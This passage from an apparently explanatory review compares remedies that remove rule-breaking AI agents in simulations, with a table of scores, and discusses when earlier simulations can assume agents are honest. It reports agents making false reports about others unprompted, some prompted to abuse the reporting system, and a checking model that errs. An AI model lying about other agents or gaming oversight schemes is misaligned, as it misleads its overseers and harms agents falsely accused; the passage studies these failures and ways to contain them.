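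Ye and Steinhardt scored each remedy on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the other agents. A score of 1 means the remedy did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns give results with fine-tuned agents, and the last gives the lowest score across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
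| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove mistaken reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing mistaken reporters worked best when prompts explicitly told agents to abuse the system, because those agents were soon removed. Among the fine-tuned chatbots, removal did worse than chance because both well-behaved agents and the small model that checks them make mistakes. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of dishonesty to expect.

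These scores count removals, so they show that a system can filter out agents that break the rules, but not that the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

### How far can the earlier simulations assume honesty?

Tzeng and colleagues assumed that all signals in the outbreak were honest. Ye and Steinhardt's results show that agents can lie about others even when no one has trained or instructed them to. The results also suggest that assuming honesty is less of a problem in the outbreak than it would be in a market. Because the café never fills up, an agent gains nothing when a healthy customer is quarantined, but it does gain when an infected one is removed. Its incentives resemble those of the fishers, who mostly told the truth. If the café had only ten seats, an agent could gain from having healthy customers quarantined, and honesty would be much harder to assume.

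A reliability score could protect such a café from false reports, and probably from false warnings, because another agent can check whether the accused was ill. It would do little against insincere hints. When David is cold to someone, he makes no claim that anyone could mark as true or false, so he could be cold to every rival without losing credibility.

The remedy also needs a rule that exists independently of the reports. Ye and Steinhardt wrote their rules in advance, and the checking model compared each agent's conduct with them. In the Classifier Norm Model of Vinitsky and colleagues, the only evidence of the norm is the record of who punished whom. If enough agents punished blue planters out of self-interest, the others would learn that planting blue is wrong, and a checker would have no written rule to show that they were mistaken.
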